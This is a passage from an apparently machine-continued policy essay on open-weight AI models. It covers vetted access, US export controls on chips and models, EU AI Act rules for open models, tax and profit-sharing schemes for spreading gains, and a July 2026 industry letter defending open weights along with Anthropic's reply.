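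Vetted access keeps the most control after release, but whoever the developer excludes misses the model's benefits. Amodei also said that Anthropic had turned away companies controlled from China. Some of them may have had ordinary uses for its models, and a refusal gives such companies a reason to use or build open ones. A lab could exclude fewer people by letting almost anyone use a model for work such as translation or accounting, and vetting them only for dangerous work such as building attacks on software. This depends on good filters, because a criminal can present an attack as routine testing.

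### Export controls

The June directive was the first time the US government had treated a leading AI model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item, according to NCUSCR, an organisation that promotes exchange between the United States and China. The directive cut off two models whose use Anthropic could monitor. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a weaker model that foreigners could download and use without anyone being able to monitor it.

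An earlier US rule also exempted open-weight models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models only, and it abandoned the rule that May. The exemption had a practical reason, because an export licence does little to restrict a file that anyone can already download. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods.

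Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical goods and a large model needs many of them. Feith (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate in June that computing power would probably decide the competition between the United States and China, and that export controls were helping to push China's chips further behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that computing power mostly determines a model's quality, because new methods spread quickly between the two countries. If that is right, chip controls could lengthen the American lead and give American labs more time to pause. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips for this purpose.

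A July 2026 article in Lawfare argues that chip controls have largely failed. After three years, Chinese models were at or near the frontier, and their share of use among the top models on OpenRouter had risen from under 2% to about 61%. But use depends on price as well as ability, so that share is a poor measure of the gap in ability between Chinese and American models, and the gap might have closed faster without the controls. Moonshot's shortage of computers when it launched Kimi K3 suggests that chips are still a constraint. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that the controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, so they need to be combined with investment at home.

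Chip controls also affect how the gains spread. If they make open models lag further behind closed ones, closed labs can charge high prices for longer. The controls can also leave people in restricted countries with open weights but too few chips to run them. They don't remove copies that people already have, and they barely hinder an attacker who can rent a few chips elsewhere.

### The EU's rules for open models

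The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for some open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. These developers must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

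The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Training takes roughly six operations per token of text for each parameter in use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Leading developers were training on close to that many tokens in 2024, so K3 very probably falls in the systemic-risk category.

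This division fits the evidence on risk fairly well, because it spares small developers most of the cost and focuses on models more likely to be dangerous. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model distilled from a much larger one may fall below the threshold and still be good at hacking.

The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the Act's useful controls on open models are mostly those that apply before release.

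### Sharing the gains while keeping the weights private

Governments can spread some of the gains from closed models through taxes. In the earlier example, the lawyer paid $10 a month for the closed model, the student had nothing, and the lab made $9.50. An open model gave the two users $10.70 and left the lab with $1. Suppose the model stays closed and the government taxes the lab $8.50, which also leaves it with $1. The government spends 50 cents of the tax on serving the model to the student, who values it at $3, and distributes the other $8 to the public. The public then gains $11 in total, and the weights stay private. The total is 30 cents higher than with the open model because the student gets the better model.

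The tax rate in this example is 89%, which few governments would choose. At 25%, the public would gain about $4.90, less than half as much as from the open model. The government would also need to stop lawyers from claiming the students' free access. But a tax on profit usually lets a company deduct its costs, so a lab that barely recovers its training costs would pay almost nothing, whereas an open model cuts the lab's revenue even if the lab hasn't yet recovered those costs.

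Taxes share the gains less well between countries than within them. The United States would collect most of the tax on American labs and would probably spend it at home. Someone in Nigeria has no claim on that revenue but can download an open model. Labs could also offer such people cheap or free hosted access, as DeepSeek does, but those users would depend on the lab to keep offering it.

Profit sharing between labs could also make the race less dangerous. Bostrom suggested that competitors own shares in each other or pledge to collaborate, so that each gains even if another wins. Suppose two labs are competing for a prize of 100, and each has an even chance of winning if both are careful. If one rushes, it adds a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, but raises its own chance of winning to 60% if there is no catastrophe. Without profit sharing, that lab would get an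 average of 50 by being careful and 0.95 × 0.6 × 100 = 57 by rushing, so it rushes.

If the winner must give the other lab a fraction *s* of the prize, being careful is still worth 50, but rushing is worth 0.95 × (60 − 20*s*). That is less than 50 when *s* is above about 0.37, so being careful becomes the better choice. If the labs share 40% of the prize, for example, rushing is worth only 49.4. Sharing the weights could also divide the prize, but unlike sharing profits, it would bring more competitors into the race. The main obstacle to sharing profits is probably legal, because competitors that own parts of each other may also stop competing on price. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between labs would need government support for legal reasons.

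Public computing capacity has more varied effects. If a government pays for researchers and small firms to run open models themselves, it spreads the gains but restores no control over the risks. If it hosts a model for them, it can monitor use and ban abusers like any other host. If it supports the training of models, it could also require safety tests and the removal of dangerous biology from the training data. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. Such models could reduce accidents among honest users, but attackers would choose less safe ones.

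None of these arrangements gives people the privacy and independence they get from having a model's weights. But people who need privacy or independence often don't need the most capable model, so a lab could serve many of them by publishing the weights of a somewhat weaker model and keeping its best model private, as OpenAI does.

### The July 2026 letter and its opponents

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open models make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. It asks policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a widely used technique and says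 governments should address unlawful copying with targeted measures.

The letter admits that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The first argument is weaker for a model more capable than every other open one, because developers can give defenders early access without giving attackers the model. The worldwide loss of Fable 5 a month earlier had shown that the second argument is stronger.

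The letter began with about 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. In *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, Park interpreted the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic as competitive positioning. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, but Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies as signatories and thinks the letter was clearly meant to discourage the US government from restricting open models in the name of safety.

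Most of the signatories have something to gain from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, and smaller signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in hosting. Companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products on AI models and benefit from cheap ones. Many of these companies would also receive some of the public money the letter requests for computing. OpenAI and Google have more mixed interests, because they publish some models but earn much more from closed ones. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine.

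Anthropic, the most prominent company to disagree, published a reply. According to Willison, it said it was not asking for a ban on open-weight models, but it warned about misuse and authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic publishes no weights and earns most of its revenue from usage fees, so it loses money when an open model catches up.

These interests are a reason to give more weight to what each side concedes, though they don't make either side wrong. Companies that profit from open models admit that nobody can take back released weights, and the company with perhaps the most to gain from a ban says it doesn't want one. The two sides therefore disagree less than their public argument suggested. Their main practical dispute is about distillation. If a crackdown on distillation made it harder for open developers to catch up, defenders would have more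 time to prepare, but Anthropic could charge high prices for longer and users would wait longer for a cheap alternative.
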